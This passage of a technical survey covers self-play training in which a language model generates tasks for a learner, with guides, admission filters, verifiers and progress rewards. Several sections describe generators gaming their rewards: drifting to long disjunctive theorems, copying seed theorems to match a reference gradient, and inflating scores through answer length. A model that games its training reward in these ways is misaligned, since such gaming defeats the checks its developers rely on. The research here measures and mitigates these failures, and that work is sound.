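Suppose the learner proves a generated theorem in two of eight attempts, and the guide rates it 4 for relevance and 1 for complexity, with no redundant premises. The reward is 0.75 × 6 = 4.5. A theorem rated 3 for complexity earns nothing, even at the ideal difficulty. Relevance matters less than one might expect, since an unrelated theorem with a simple conclusion can score 4 out of a possible 8.

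Bailey and colleagues measured the share of the 3,323 theorems that the learner had proved at least once, and fitted an S-shaped curve to its growth. The fitted ceiling for Self-Guided Self-Play was 7 per cent higher than for the best method that used reinforcement learning on the original theorems alone. Self-Guided Self-Play passed that method's ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds. After about 200 rounds, the small model had proved more of the theorems than a 671-billion-parameter version could in four attempts each, but the comparison favours the small model because it had practised on the same theorems throughout.

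The method also proved almost 10 per cent of the 1,346 theorems that reinforcement learning alone never proved. But it had twice as many attempts, and a second run of reinforcement learning might have proved some of them too. Because the aim was to solve a fixed set, these results do not show how well the learner would do on new theorems.

### What each part contributes

Without the guide, the generator's reward depends only on difficulty, though the generator still sees an unsolved theorem each time. The effect of this appeared only after about 4 million generated outputs, so a shorter experiment would not have shown it. The generator then began to produce many more theorems of usable difficulty, but the learner's progress on the original theorems did not speed up. Over 80 per cent of the generated theorems now had disjunctive conclusions ("A or B or C"), compared with less than 10 per cent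 of the originals, and the conclusions grew to nearly ten times the original average length.

The damage to the target was modest. The fitted ceiling was 65.5 per cent without the guide and 67.1 per cent with it. Refitting the curve to random halves of the data moved the ceiling by about 1.1 points, so the 1.6-point difference is weak evidence by itself, although the full method was ahead throughout the run.

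Showing the generator unsolved theorems made a much larger difference. When Bailey and colleagues removed both the unsolved theorems and the guide, the generator still wrote plenty of difficult theorems, but the learner did no better than with reinforcement learning alone. Most of the method's advantage therefore came from tying each generated task to a real one. The gradient from a lemma written for a particular theorem probably has a higher cosine similarity with the target gradient than one from an arbitrary theorem of the same difficulty.

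A generator that was left untrained but still shown the unsolved theorems avoided the drift towards disjunctions and did better than reinforcement learning alone. But the learner soon mastered the kinds of theorem it produced, which left less useful practice. The trained generator without a guide did better than the untrained one despite its convoluted theorems, so rewarding difficulty helped even though the reward was flawed.

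Whether a difficulty reward helps also depends on how the learner trains. With CISPO, which compares attempts within a group much as GRPO does, the learner's proofs quickly became almost identical from one attempt to the next. Solve rates then clustered at 0 and 1, where the generator earns no reward, and the fitted ceiling was essentially the same as for CISPO without generated theorems.

### The guide as a proxy

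The guide's score is only an estimate of usefulness, and the generator is trained to raise it. Longer training could in principle find theorems that the guide overrates, just as optimisation finds answers that a reward model overrates. The guide does not learn during the run, so it cannot adapt if the generator finds new ways to get inflated scores.

The guide's scores were high from the start and stayed there, so the generator's total reward rose mainly because the difficulty factor improved. The guide may therefore have worked more like a constraint than a goal, because the generator already wrote relevant, clear theorems and lost reward whenever it stopped doing so. This is encouraging, but a steady score cannot rule out exploitation, because a theorem that exploits a flaw in the guide also scores highly.

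The low share of disjunctions is weak evidence too. Bailey and colleagues wrote the guide's instructions after a long trial run, in which they repeatedly looked for flaws in the generated theorems and instructed the guide to mark them down. The final instructions name disjunctions. The main experiment therefore shows that the guide can suppress a fault people have already noticed, but not that it would detect a new one.

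The learner's results are better evidence, because Lean checks them and the guide doesn't influence them. The learner's success on the original theorems rose steadily throughout the run. For the last 300 theorems it proved, the generated lemmas also became more likely to be suitable for training as the learner got closer to proving each theorem. This would be expected if the lemmas were helping, but a learner improving for other reasons would also solve more of the lemmas.

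Hand-written standards of quality can differ widely between subjects. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a generator of optimisation problems, such as planning production under limited resources. It rewards valid problems whose variables and constraints are closely connected, and reports better results than with a reward based on solve rates. The Lean guide, by contrast, penalises complicated conclusions. Both choices may be right for their subjects, but each depends on people knowing in advance what a useful problem looks like.

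Bailey and colleagues expect that a fixed guide won't be enough for the hardest theorems, because the kind of lemma that helps will change as the learner improves. They suggest training the guide on the learner's results, for instance by scoring generated theorems highly if they soon led to a proof of the original.

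## Filtering generated tasks before training

In Self-Guided Self-Play, a low score from the guide reduces the generator's reward, but the learner still attempts the theorem and may train on its proofs. An *admission filter* instead tests each generated task before training and discards any that fail. The filter controls which tasks the learner practises on, while the reward controls which answers become more probable. Most attempts to stabilise training on generated tasks have changed the reward. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, varied the two controls separately and concluded that the filter matters more.

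### Seven combinations of filter and reward

Pu and colleagues used a single model, Qwen3-4B-Base, as both generator and learner. The generator writes a short Python program, an input and the output it expects, and the learner predicts what the program will print. The filter runs each program twice and admits the task only if the program finishes without an error and gives the same output both times. With the filter off, every readable task enters training.

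The learner's reward had two versions. The checked reward was 1 if the prediction matched the program's actual output. The agreement reward was the share of the 16 attempts that gave the same answer, so an answer that 12 attempts shared earned 0.75 whether or not it was right. The generator's reward was 1 − s, where s is the learner's solve rate. To calculate s, one version compared the learner's answers with the program's actual output, and the other compared them with the output the generator claimed.

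They ran seven of the eight possible combinations for up to 700 steps. The table gives the model's accuracy on held-out problems, first in Python and then in a small artificial language.

| Generator's reward | Learner's reward | Filter | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Actual output | Checked | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Actual output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
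| Claimed output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Actual output | Checked | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Claimed output | Checked | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Actual output | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Claimed output | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, the agreement reward worked almost as well as the checked reward when the filter was on. Without the filter, every Python run fell below 0.01, even when both rewards came from running the programs.

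The checked rewards failed because some programs have no single correct output. In the extreme case, a program prints a random number that nobody can predict, so the learner's solve rate, s, is near zero and the generator's reward, 1 − s, is near its maximum. Pu and colleagues found that the unfiltered training pool filled with programs whose output depended on randomised internals, side effects or how decimals were displayed, and the checked reward then carried almost no information.

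The small language tests this explanation. It has 15 operators and two integer variables, and every valid expression gives exactly one integer. Without the filter, the two runs with a checked learner's reward stayed near their starting accuracy, while the two with an agreement reward fell well below it. Ambiguous programs therefore explain the collapse under checked rewards, but agreement can drift away from correctness without them. (The test had only 150 problems, a standard error of about 4 points, so the gains of the filtered runs in this language are much less certain than the fall to 0.18.)

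Pu and colleagues say a strict filter is enough to keep training stable under every reward they tested, but their runs may have been too short to show this. The filter may only delay a collapse. Their 700 steps, at eight tasks each, covered 5,600 tasks, while the majority-vote runs on DAPO described earlier peaked after 6,400 to 9,600 tasks and then collapsed. The comparison is inexact because the DAPO problems were not written by a generator.

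### Why the reward does not remove bad tasks

A checked reward can keep bad tasks from influencing training, since when all 16 attempts at a program fail, each attempt gets a weight of zero. An agreement reward has the opposite effect, because on a program with no predictable output, the attempts can earn the full reward by all answering 0, and nothing in the program points to a different answer. On a clear program, attempts that work through the code correctly will disagree with attempts that answer 0. Pu and colleagues conclude that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous tasks.

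They tracked the problem as the learner's average agreement reward minus its accuracy on training tasks. Without the filter, this gap reached about 1.0 within roughly 200 steps, so the attempts agreed almost completely and were almost all wrong. With the filter and the same rewards, the gap stayed small. But it is an average over all tasks, so it does not directly show that bad tasks earned more than good ones.

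In the unfiltered Python runs with an agreement reward, the learner collapsed into complete agreement sooner when the generator's reward used actual outputs than when it used claimed ones. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They attribute it to a generator with checked rewards writing cleaner programs, on which the learner's attempts converge more quickly, while a learner rewarded for agreement gets no extra reward for converging on the correct output. With the filter on, the same pair of rewards led to an accuracy of 0.67.

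This explanation fits poorly with the claim that ambiguous tasks are the easiest to agree on. The finding also concerns speed in one pair of Python runs. In the small language, the run with the checked generator ended higher, at 0.38 versus 0.18. It is safer to conclude that checking the generator's reward does not make up for leaving the learner's reward unchecked.

### Small leaks

Pu and colleagues next let a fixed fraction of the failed programs through the filter, while using the agreement reward and scoring the generator on its claimed outputs. When they admitted 5 per cent of failures, the gap between reward and accuracy on training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on held-out problems of the same type barely changed, from 0.674 to 0.668. Held-out accuracy was still 0.651 when they admitted 20 per cent of failures, but only 0.004 when they admitted 40 per cent.

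The failure took longer to show up in an average that also included other kinds of task. At a 40 per cent leak, this average was 0.329, slightly above its value before training, and it fell below that value only at 70 per cent. Comparing it with the strictly filtered run, which reached 0.619, would have revealed the problem earlier.

A leak of 5 per cent does not mean that 5 per cent of the training tasks are bad. If a share v of the generator's programs pass the test and the filter admits a fraction ε of the rest, the bad share of the admitted tasks is

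ε(1 − v)/[v + ε(1 − v)]

With ε = 0.05, contamination is about 5 per cent if half of the programs pass, but 31 per cent if only a tenth pass. A generator that gets worse therefore contaminates its own training more, even with the same filter.

To test whether a leak is safer later in training, Pu and colleagues kept the filter strict for 150 steps and then admitted 5 per cent of the tasks that failed it. At step 450 accuracy was 0.420, compared with 0.674 for the strict run. This result is hard to reconcile with the 0.668 accuracy of the run that leaked at the same rate from the start. Chance variation between runs may be large.

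The strict filter had the best results, but the learner also stopped improving after about step 440, when it had exhausted the stored tasks. Late in the run, fewer than 1 per cent of the generator's proposals entered the training pool. Pu and colleagues attribute the shortage to a separate difficulty requirement, because small leaks in the filter did not enlarge the pool. They suggest adding outside tasks periodically instead of loosening the filter.

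### How accurate the checks must be

Errors in marking do much less harm when the tasks are fixed. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse a grader that accepts correct answers with probability a and wrong answers with probability b. The average reward for a correct answer then exceeds that for a wrong one by

J = a − b

As with the randomly flipped rewards described earlier, the sign of J determines whether training makes correct answers more or less common. In this model, the size of J affects only the speed of training. A grader that accepts 80 per cent of correct answers and 40 per cent of wrong ones has J = 0.4, and a learner trained with it eventually reaches the same accuracy as one trained with a perfect grader. In experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems, the effect of training also reversed at J = 0.

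Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured the loss from verifier errors over a limited amount of training. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 374 basic Python problems and inverted all the test results for randomly chosen groups of attempts. Inverting up to 20 per cent of the groups changed the final score by less than 1 point on average, and inverting 30 per cent lowered it by about 2 points. Performance dropped substantially at 40 per cent. The confidence intervals include larger losses, up to 2.9 points at 20 per cent.

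Plesner and colleagues drew new grading errors each time a problem came up, so no wrong answer could succeed reliably. A real grader may accept the same mistake every time. When a 4-billion-parameter model replaced the tests as the grader, the best score was 0.704, compared with 0.900 for training on the real tests. A 30-billion-parameter grader led to a score of 0.871. The theory of Rad and colleagues also applies only when errors are uniform. Suppose a grader accepts 90 per cent of correct answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones on average, but always accepts one particular wrong answer. J, the difference between the two rates, is 0.8, yet that wrong answer receives more reward on average than a correct one and will eventually displace it.

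Pu and colleagues observe that their leaking filter has J = 1 − ε, which is positive whenever the leak is below 100 per cent, yet training collapsed at a 40 per cent leak. They attribute the collapse to feedback, in which bad tasks influence the generator and it then writes more of them. This is plausible, but one value of J describes how answers are marked and the other describes how tasks are selected. A task with no definite answer can be useless even if it is marked perfectly.

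A theory of selection came earlier. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, asked how good a filter must be when a model trains on generated answers. Suppose a fraction p of the answers are wrong, and the filter keeps correct ones with probability φ and wrong ones with probability ψ. The kept data contain more correct than wrong answers when (1 − p)φ > pψ, which rearranges to

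p < 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

For simple two-class problems with unlimited data, Feng and colleagues prove that the trained model is perfectly accurate if the share of wrong answers before filtering is below a threshold, and always wrong if it is above. Without a filter, the threshold is 50 per cent. A filter that keeps 90 per cent of correct answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones raises it to 75 per cent. A filter that keeps 30 per cent of correct answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones does the same, because only the ratio between the two rates matters when data are unlimited.

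One test of the formula used a network that computes the eigenvalues of small matrices and was right to within 1 per cent on about a fifth of them. A new model trained on 10 million of its unfiltered answers did worse than the original. Perfect filtering nearly doubled the accuracy. The new model overtook the original once the threshold 1/(1 + ψ/φ) reached about 0.65, which means letting through roughly half of the wrong answers. For a generator that is wrong four times out of five, the theorem would require 0.80. The formula ranked filters well but did not predict exactly when the new model would overtake the original, perhaps because wrong eigenvalues differ from one another, unlike errors in a two-class problem.

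A filter has to separate good from bad among the outputs of a particular generator, and a more capable model isn't necessarily better at this. In a second experiment, Feng and colleagues trained on news summaries written by Llama-2. Selecting the summaries with Llama-2 worked better than selecting them with Llama-3, even though Llama-3 writes better summaries. Llama-3's selections worked about as well as random ones.

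The threshold applies to a single round of training. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies repeated rounds in linear regression and proves that the model converges to the value the filter is centered on. Suppose the true slope of a line is 2.0 and the filter accepts points near a line of slope 2.1. A model that starts at 1.8 improves until it reaches 2.0, then gets worse and settles at 2.1. The strictness of the filter changes only how fast this happens. A few successful rounds are therefore weak evidence that a biased filter is safe to use indefinitely.

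### Filters that favour bad tasks

R-Zero filters its generated questions, keeping those on which a moderate share of the learner's answers agree. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, had GPT-5.6-Sol, a much stronger model, judge samples of these questions. The share judged valid, meaning free of contradictions, missing conditions and ambiguity, fell from 76.5 per cent in the first round to 39.5 per cent in the fifth. Among fifth-round questions that passed the filter, 27.6 per cent were valid, so invalid questions were about 1.7 times as likely as valid ones to pass. Defective questions tend to divide the learner's answers, which is R-Zero's measure of suitable difficulty.

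Li and colleagues then trained one copy of a model on 1,273 of these questions, 507 of them invalid, and a second copy on the same set after GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired the 507. The model averaged 46.2 on seven mathematics benchmarks before training, 46.5 after training on the original set, and 49.9 after training on the repaired set, so the invalid questions had cancelled nearly all the benefit of the valid ones.

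R-Quest first trains the learner to answer "INVALID" when a question is defective, using examples that GPT-5.6-Sol labelled. During self-play, it rejects any question that the learner marks invalid in at least five of nine attempts. It also penalises the generator for such questions and for repeating the same type of task. After ten rounds, R-Quest scored 51.9, while R-Zero had fallen to 34.6. Without the validity check, R-Quest also collapsed in the later rounds.

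By the tenth round, the learner rejected 86 per cent of invalid questions in a held-out set, but its overall accuracy implies that it also rejected about 40 per cent of the valid ones. According to the theory of Feng and colleagues, this trade-off is acceptable when questions are plentiful. GPT-5.6-Sol both labelled the training examples and judged the results, so the reported gains in validity could partly reflect errors it made in both roles.

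### Formal verification as the strictest filter

Tests on examples can accept wrong programs. A program that returns "true" only for the number 3 passes a test that checks whether it recognises 3 as prime. Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Propose, Solve, Verify*, avoid this with Verus, a tool that tries to prove that a Rust program meets its specification for every permitted input. Each round works as follows:

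1. The generator sees example specifications labelled by difficulty and writes new ones.
2. Verus checks each new specification with a placeholder program, and the system discards malformed ones.
3. The learner makes ten attempts at each remaining specification, and Verus checks the programs.
4. The learner trains on at most one verified program for each specification.

Verus accepts only programs that meet the specification (it is *sound*), but it also rejects some correct programs (it is not *complete*). Wilf and colleagues therefore train only on accepted programs and never penalise rejected ones.

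A 3-billion-parameter model solved 65.6 per cent of the problems in the Dafny2Verus benchmark at the first attempt after training on the benchmark's specifications and generated ones. When it trained on all the programs it wrote instead of only the verified ones, it solved 31.8 per cent. A model trained on verified programs without any generated specifications solved 34.5 per cent, so the generated tasks helped only when the programs were verified.

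Only 47.7 per cent of the distinct specifications were well formed. Removing the check for malformed specifications would not have reduced accuracy, because no program can pass a malformed specification, but the learner's attempts would have used 2.1 times as much computation.

A sound verifier cannot guarantee that a specification is worth satisfying. For example, if a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that returns an empty list satisfies it. *ANCORA* (Yang, 2026) adds a filter against specifications that impose no requirements, and trains the generator as well as the learner. It builds further tasks from a new task only if the learner has produced a verified solution to it. The method reached 81.5 per cent on Dafny2Verus, or 74.3 per cent with the prompt format of Wilf and colleagues, though in a single run and after a different warm-up.

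Some of Yang's other runs collapsed even though Verus checked every solution. When only the generator's part of the training was active, its tasks became either unsolvable or trivial, and accuracy fell below its starting value by step 400. Another run, with a different generator reward and different rules for choosing examples, climbed to 51 per cent and then fell to 12. These failures suggest that a strict filter is not always enough to keep training stable.

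### Valid tasks that do not help

Even a filter that makes no mistakes can worsen the mix of tasks. Suppose a generator writes nine algebra problems for every geometry problem, and 80 per cent of the algebra but only 40 per cent of the geometry is valid. Removing every invalid problem reduces geometry's share of the tasks from 10 per cent to about 5.

A validity test also cannot detect repetition. In R-Zero's fifth round, Li and colleagues found that three types of question made up 59.5 per cent of a sample that had passed the filter. R-Zero penalises questions with similar wording, but its similarity measure split the most common type into 22 groups, so the penalty on each was small.

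R-Quest compares each question with eight others from the same batch and withholds the generator's difficulty reward if any of them is the same type of task. If that type makes up a share p of the batch, the question passes with probability of about (1 − p)⁸, or 43 per cent for p = 0.1 and 6 per cent for p = 0.3. Using 16 comparisons reduced repetition further but lowered scores. Li and colleagues suspect that the stricter test also suppressed harder versions of familiar problems, which the learner still needed.

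Filtering generated tasks for validity is not enough to make them useful. The clearest evidence is in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, where provable theorems written without reference to the unsolved theorems did not help the learner prove more of the unsolved ones. A validity filter can also discard tasks that would have helped, since many of the questions that improved Sundaram and colleagues' learner came with wrong answers.

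## Rewarding the task generator for progress on real tasks

A generated task can be valid and suitably difficult without helping the learner solve any real problem. A *progress reward* measures this help directly: the learner trains on some generated tasks and then attempts real ones, and the generator earns a reward for the improvement. If X is a set of tasks written by a generator with parameters φ, the outer loop raises

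G(φ) = average of [T̂(θ′(X)) − T̂(θ)] over sets X

where θ′(X) stands for the learner's parameters after training on X, and T̂ is its accuracy on a sample of real tasks. Researchers call this a two-level (or bilevel) objective, because computing G even once requires a run of the inner loop. To find the exact gradient of G, one would have to differentiate through every step of that run. A simpler approach is to ignore what happens inside the run and use only the final score.

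Ferreira, Nierhoff and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Synthetic Environments and Reward Networks for Reinforcement Learning*, took the simpler approach on two small control problems, including balancing a pole on a cart. They replaced the simulator with a neural network that produces the next state and reward for each action. In each round they made 16 randomly altered copies of this network, trained a new agent in each, and tested the agents in the real environment. They then moved the network's parameters towards the copies whose agents had done well. The network didn't have to imitate real physics, but agents trained in it could balance the pole in the real environment, and they learned 30 to 65 per cent faster than agents trained there.

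However, agents with other learning rates and sizes learned poorly from networks evolved with one fixed type of agent. Varying these settings during the search largely solved the problem. The search also needed more interaction with the real environment than training one agent there, so it is worthwhile only if many agents use the result.

### How SOAR works

Sundaram and colleagues call their version SOAR. The generator and learner start as separate copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the real tasks are the problems that this model failed in all 128 attempts. Half of these problems are available during training, and the other half serve as the final test. Each round works as follows:

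1. The generator writes 256 problems with answers, which a program divides into four sets of 64.
2. For each set, four copies of the learner train for ten gradient steps, using eight problems per step.
3. Each copy attempts 64 real problems from the training half. The set's reward is the copies' average accuracy minus the learner's accuracy before the ten steps.
4. Every problem in the set receives this reward, and the generator takes a gradient step.
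5. If the average reward over the last three rounds exceeds one percentage point, a copy trained on the best set becomes the new learner. Otherwise the program discards all the copies.

The fifth step, *promotion*, makes the generator adapt, because later rewards measure improvement over the new learner. In one run, rewards fell after each promotion and then recovered as the generator found more suitable problems. Generators trained without promotion wrote less useful questions. The runs lasted up to 200 rounds and included at most four promotions.

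The reward is coarse. Solving one more problem out of 64 raises a copy's accuracy by 1.6 points, which is more than the promotion threshold, so smaller gains show up only in averages. The 64 problems in a set also share one reward, so a good problem in a poor set gets a low reward. If all 64 contribute independently and equally to the differences between sets, the correlation between a problem's contribution and its reward is 1/√64, or 0.125. Random variation in the learner's training reduces the correlation further.

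The generator never sees the real problems and gets the same general instructions in every round. It could still overfit to the few hundred problems used to compute its reward, so the results below come from the other half.

### Gains on the hard problems

Sundaram and colleagues collected the questions from the sets that had led to promotions, between 128 and 256 per run. They then trained a new copy of the original model on these questions and the real training problems. The table shows the percentage of test problems that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts (its *pass@32*). MATH and HARP are collections of competition problems.

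| Training data | MATH | HARP |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.5 | 6.4 |
| Real hard problems only | 9.6 | 8.2 |
| + 128 questions from difficulty-rewarded generators | 14.1 | 9.6 |
| + questions from SOAR's promoted sets | 18.9 | 12.3 |
| + 128 ordinary MATH problems | 21.8 | 11.9 |
| + 6,750 ordinary MATH problems | 22.0 | 16.2 |

Compared with training on the hard problems alone, SOAR's questions raised scores by 9.3 points on MATH and 4.2 on HARP. On OlympiadBench, which played no part in the reward, pass@32 rose from 6.9 per cent to 10.6 with questions from the MATH runs and 12.0 with questions from the HARP runs. Results varied considerably between runs, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points for SOAR on MATH.

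The model still failed most of the time. On MATH, 1.7 per cent of single attempts succeeded, compared with 0.5 per cent after direct training. But even occasional successes give reinforcement learning a training signal. After practising on generated questions for 64 steps, the model switched to real MATH problems only and kept improving.

Each SOAR run used 32 GPUs for 48 to 60 hours, or about 1,500 to 1,900 GPU-hours, because 200 rounds involve 3,200 short training runs. As a control, Sundaram and colleagues gave direct training four times as many attempts per problem, which raised pass@32 on MATH only to 12.4. The control probably used around 400 GPU-hours, so direct training could still do better with SOAR's full budget.

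Where ordinary exercises exist, they are more practical than SOAR. On MATH, 128 existing problems helped more than SOAR's questions did and required no search. The case for SOAR is therefore strongest in subjects that lack suitable easier problems.

### Comparison with a difficulty reward

The three difficulty-rewarded generators in the table followed the same procedure as SOAR, but with the difficulty reward from *Absolute Zero*. Questions from one of them led to little or no progress on any of the three collections. None of the eight progress-rewarded generators failed in this way. This is weak evidence that progress rewards are more reliable, because if both kinds were equally likely to fail, a single failure among the 11 would be a difficulty-rewarded generator 27 per cent of the time.

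The generators differ much more clearly in variety. Sundaram and colleagues measured this with the Vendi score, which estimates the number of distinct concepts in a set of questions. For 128 questions, the score was 34.9 with the untrained generator, 32.0 to 34.7 with progress-rewarded ones, and 10.8 with difficulty-rewarded ones. A difficulty reward scores each question separately, so a generator can be rewarded 64 times for the same question. A progress reward discourages such repetition to some extent, since 64 versions of one exercise are unlikely to teach much more than a few of them.

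However, the baseline had no penalty for similar questions, and Huang and colleagues found that such a penalty made a large difference in R-Zero. A progress reward may also preserve variety partly because it is noisy and changes the generator slowly. Training with it still raised the share of questions that were complete and solvable from 54 per cent to 70 per cent.

### Useful questions with wrong answers

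Sundaram and colleagues used Claude 4.5 Sonnet as a judge, and by its assessment only 32.8 per cent of the questions in the promoted sets had a fully correct answer. About 63 per cent were well posed, meaning complete and solvable. Questions from the difficulty-rewarded generators had correct answers more often, 55.5 per cent of the time, but helped less. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that, for a model that has stopped improving, the structure of a question matters more than whether its answer is correct.

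The way rewards are computed helps explain why wrong answers did so little damage. A wrong answer misleads the learner only if some of the learner's attempts reproduce the mistake. If none do, all the attempts get the same mark for correctness, and that part of the reward has no effect on the gradient step. In a quarter of the questions, the generator made an arithmetic error, which a learner that calculates correctly would rarely repeat.

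Such questions can still provide some practice. The learner received 120 points for a matching answer, at least 10 for any other answer in the required format, and none for a missing answer, so it could learn to finish its work and present a result. But this can't be the whole explanation, because questions from the untrained generator passed the same format check and helped less reliably.

These results are consistent with the experiments in which training collapsed without a filter. SOAR requires answers that a program can read, and it keeps a set of questions only after the learner has improved on real problems, which tests the set as a whole. The training loop in Pu and colleagues' unfiltered runs did not measure real performance. SOAR's learner also received at most 256 generated questions, along with hundreds of real problems with correct answers.

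The results also do not show that correct answers are unimportant. The difficulty-rewarded questions were more often correct but also far less varied, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of correctness from that of variety. Repairing SOAR's questions, as Li and colleagues did with R-Zero's, would show how much the wrong answers hurt training, but Sundaram and colleagues did not try this.

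### Estimating progress from gradients

SOAR uses most of its computation to train learners that it then discards. *CompassPlay* (2026) estimates the improvement without training learners, using the same first-order approximation as the gradient-alignment inequality. In its main experiment, a coding model writes programming tasks and attempts each one eight times. If some but not all attempts succeed, a program calculates the gradient of the model's loss on a verified solution (the loss is high when the model gives the solution a low probability). The generator's reward is the cosine between this gradient and the average gradient on 32 real mathematics problems with worked solutions. The program recalculates both gradients as the model learns, and the generator never sees the 32 problems.

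The improvement from a small step is roughly proportional to the *inner product* of the two gradients, but the inner product also grows with the length of the task's gradient. Suppose the reference gradient has length 1. Task A has a gradient of length 1 and a cosine of 0.6, while task B has a gradient of length 5 and a cosine of 0.2. The inner products are 0.6 and 1.0, so rewarding the inner product would favour task B, although its gradient points mostly in irrelevant directions. A generator could exploit this by writing tasks whose solutions the model considers unlikely.

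The earlier inequality supports using the cosine. With the best step size for each task, the guaranteed gain depends on the square of the cosine and not on the gradient's length, so the guaranteed gain from task A is nine times that from task B. In a comparison with one run of each, the inner product scored higher on mathematics until about step 160, but the cosine finished ahead. Over the last quarter of training, the cosine averaged 2.3 points higher on coding and 3.0 points higher on mathematics.

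Over three runs of each method on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the cosine reward beat the difficulty reward from *Absolute Zero* by 1.5 points on coding and 2.7 on mathematics. The coding gain is about 3.5 times its standard error, but the mathematics gain is only 1.5 times its standard error, so it is less certain. All the generated tasks involved code, and mathematics influenced training only through the reference gradient. The difficulty reward gave no benefit in mathematics, averaging 47.7 compared with 48.0 in a single run without generator training.

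Training for 200 steps took 95 GPU-hours with the cosine reward and 71 with the difficulty reward. After 69 GPU-hours of each, the cosine reward led by only 1.0 points on coding and 0.7 on mathematics. A version of SOAR built for the same system took 109 GPU-hours for 20 steps, about 11 times as much per step as the cosine reward, and ended below the original model on both subjects.

This comparison helps estimate cost but is weak evidence of how well SOAR works. The published SOAR runs lasted up to 200 rounds and kept the generator and learner separate. The reimplementation was a single run in which both roles shared one set of parameters, so every noisy update to the generator also changed the learner.

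### Copying the reference

A second experiment in *CompassPlay* showed how a generator can exploit the cosine reward. It adapted the theorem-proving system of Bailey and colleagues, but without a separate set of reference problems. The generator received a seed, a theorem that the learner had already proved, and wrote a new theorem. The reference gradient came from the learner's proof of the seed.

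The generator can match that gradient most easily by resubmitting the seed with different names. By iteration 75, 96 per cent of the theorems that qualified for a reward were near-copies of their seeds, with a Jaccard similarity above 0.8 (the number of distinct tokens that two texts share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them). At iteration 39, 77.5 per cent were exact copies apart from names and spacing. With a difficulty reward, fewer than 1 per cent were near-copies by iteration 40.

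The remedy was to multiply the cosine by a novelty factor:

reward = cosine × (1 − Jaccard similarity to the seed)

A copy with a cosine of 0.98 and a token similarity of 0.95 now gets a reward of 0.05, while a related theorem with a cosine of 0.5 and a token similarity of 0.4 gets 0.30. The share of near-copies stayed below 0.5 per cent from iteration 60 onwards. But the factor compares only tokens, so a generator could presumably evade it by restating the seed in different notation.

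With the novelty factor, the learner proved as many theorems in 93 iterations as it did in 150 with the difficulty reward, which saved 40 per cent of the GPU-hours. The lead after 150 iterations was small, at 2,031 theorems to 2,010, but progress is slow by then, so a 1 per cent lead corresponds to a large difference in time. Each method had only one run. The cosine reward without the novelty factor also stayed slightly ahead of the difficulty reward on average, despite all the copying, so the number of theorems proved seems to be an insensitive measure of how useful the generated theorems were.

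Sundaram and colleagues had the same problem in early trials. Generators that saw sample questions often copied them, so the researchers removed the samples. But hiding the real tasks isn't always necessary. Bailey and colleagues let their generator see theorems that the learner had not yet proved, and this was the most valuable part of their method. An exact copy of such a theorem will usually earn nothing, because the generator gets no reward when all of the learner's attempts fail.

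Other easily computed substitutes for measured progress need similar safeguards. *Ask to Distill* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) generates questions for a learner that imitates a stronger model's token probabilities. The generator's reward is high when the two models disagree but the stronger one still gives high probability to tokens that are likely under the learner. Adding up this signal over an answer would reward questions for leading to long answers, so the method divides the sum by a power of the length and adds a length penalty and a penalty for similar questions. The division removes only part of the incentive. If the power is one half, an answer four times as long yields twice the reward for the same average signal, before the length penalty.

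Training on the resulting questions raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's average on six mathematics benchmarks to 46.2, compared with 41.1 for questions from an untrained generator and 43.0 for real questions. The reward still measures how much the learner could learn from the stronger model and does not involve any real tasks.

### How the optimiser changes a task's value

A cosine between raw gradients also ignores how the learner actually trains. To see what an exact score would be, give each task a weight wᵢ in the training loss and consider one ordinary gradient step:

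θ′ = θ − ηΣwᵢgᵢ

where gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on task i. If L is the loss on the reference tasks, then slightly increasing wᵢ changes L(θ′) at the rate

−η gᵢ·∇L(θ′)

This inner product is similar to the one behind the cosine reward, except that the reference gradient is taken at the end of the step. Over many steps, the exact score also includes each task's effect on all later steps.

Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, calculated this derivative through up to 96 training steps and used it to reward a generator for each text it wrote. They prove that the method closely approximates the gradient of the full two-level objective if the learner takes small enough steps on large batches. To test the method's precision, they trained a generator to paraphrase Wikipedia articles so that GPT-2, an older language model, would have a QR code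 in its weights after training on the paraphrases, and the QR code appeared.

The method failed when they calculated the score for plain gradient steps, even with a single step, for which the score is an inner product of gradients. It worked when the calculation included Adam, a standard optimiser that rescales the step for each parameter. This suggests that a score should reflect the optimiser in use. Simpler scores may still be useful, though, because drawing an image in a model's weights probably demands far more precision than improving at mathematics. The QR code also shows that an accurate progress reward can steer a learner towards any differentiable quantity, whether or not it is worth pursuing.

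In *OptimSyn*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write guidelines for question writers, using the cosine similarity between gradients, adjusted for the Adam optimizer, as the reward. They found that generated examples were useful for training when their gradients resembled those of the validation questions, whereas similarity in meaning was a poor predictor of usefulness. The method raised a model's accuracy on history questions to 57.0 per cent, compared with 52.8 for the best existing dataset they tried, though it did not lead on every benchmark. In medicine, they computed the reward from the official test questions of MedQA, a medical examination benchmark, so the model's MedQA score is probably not an independent measure of progress.

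### Tasks that are better together

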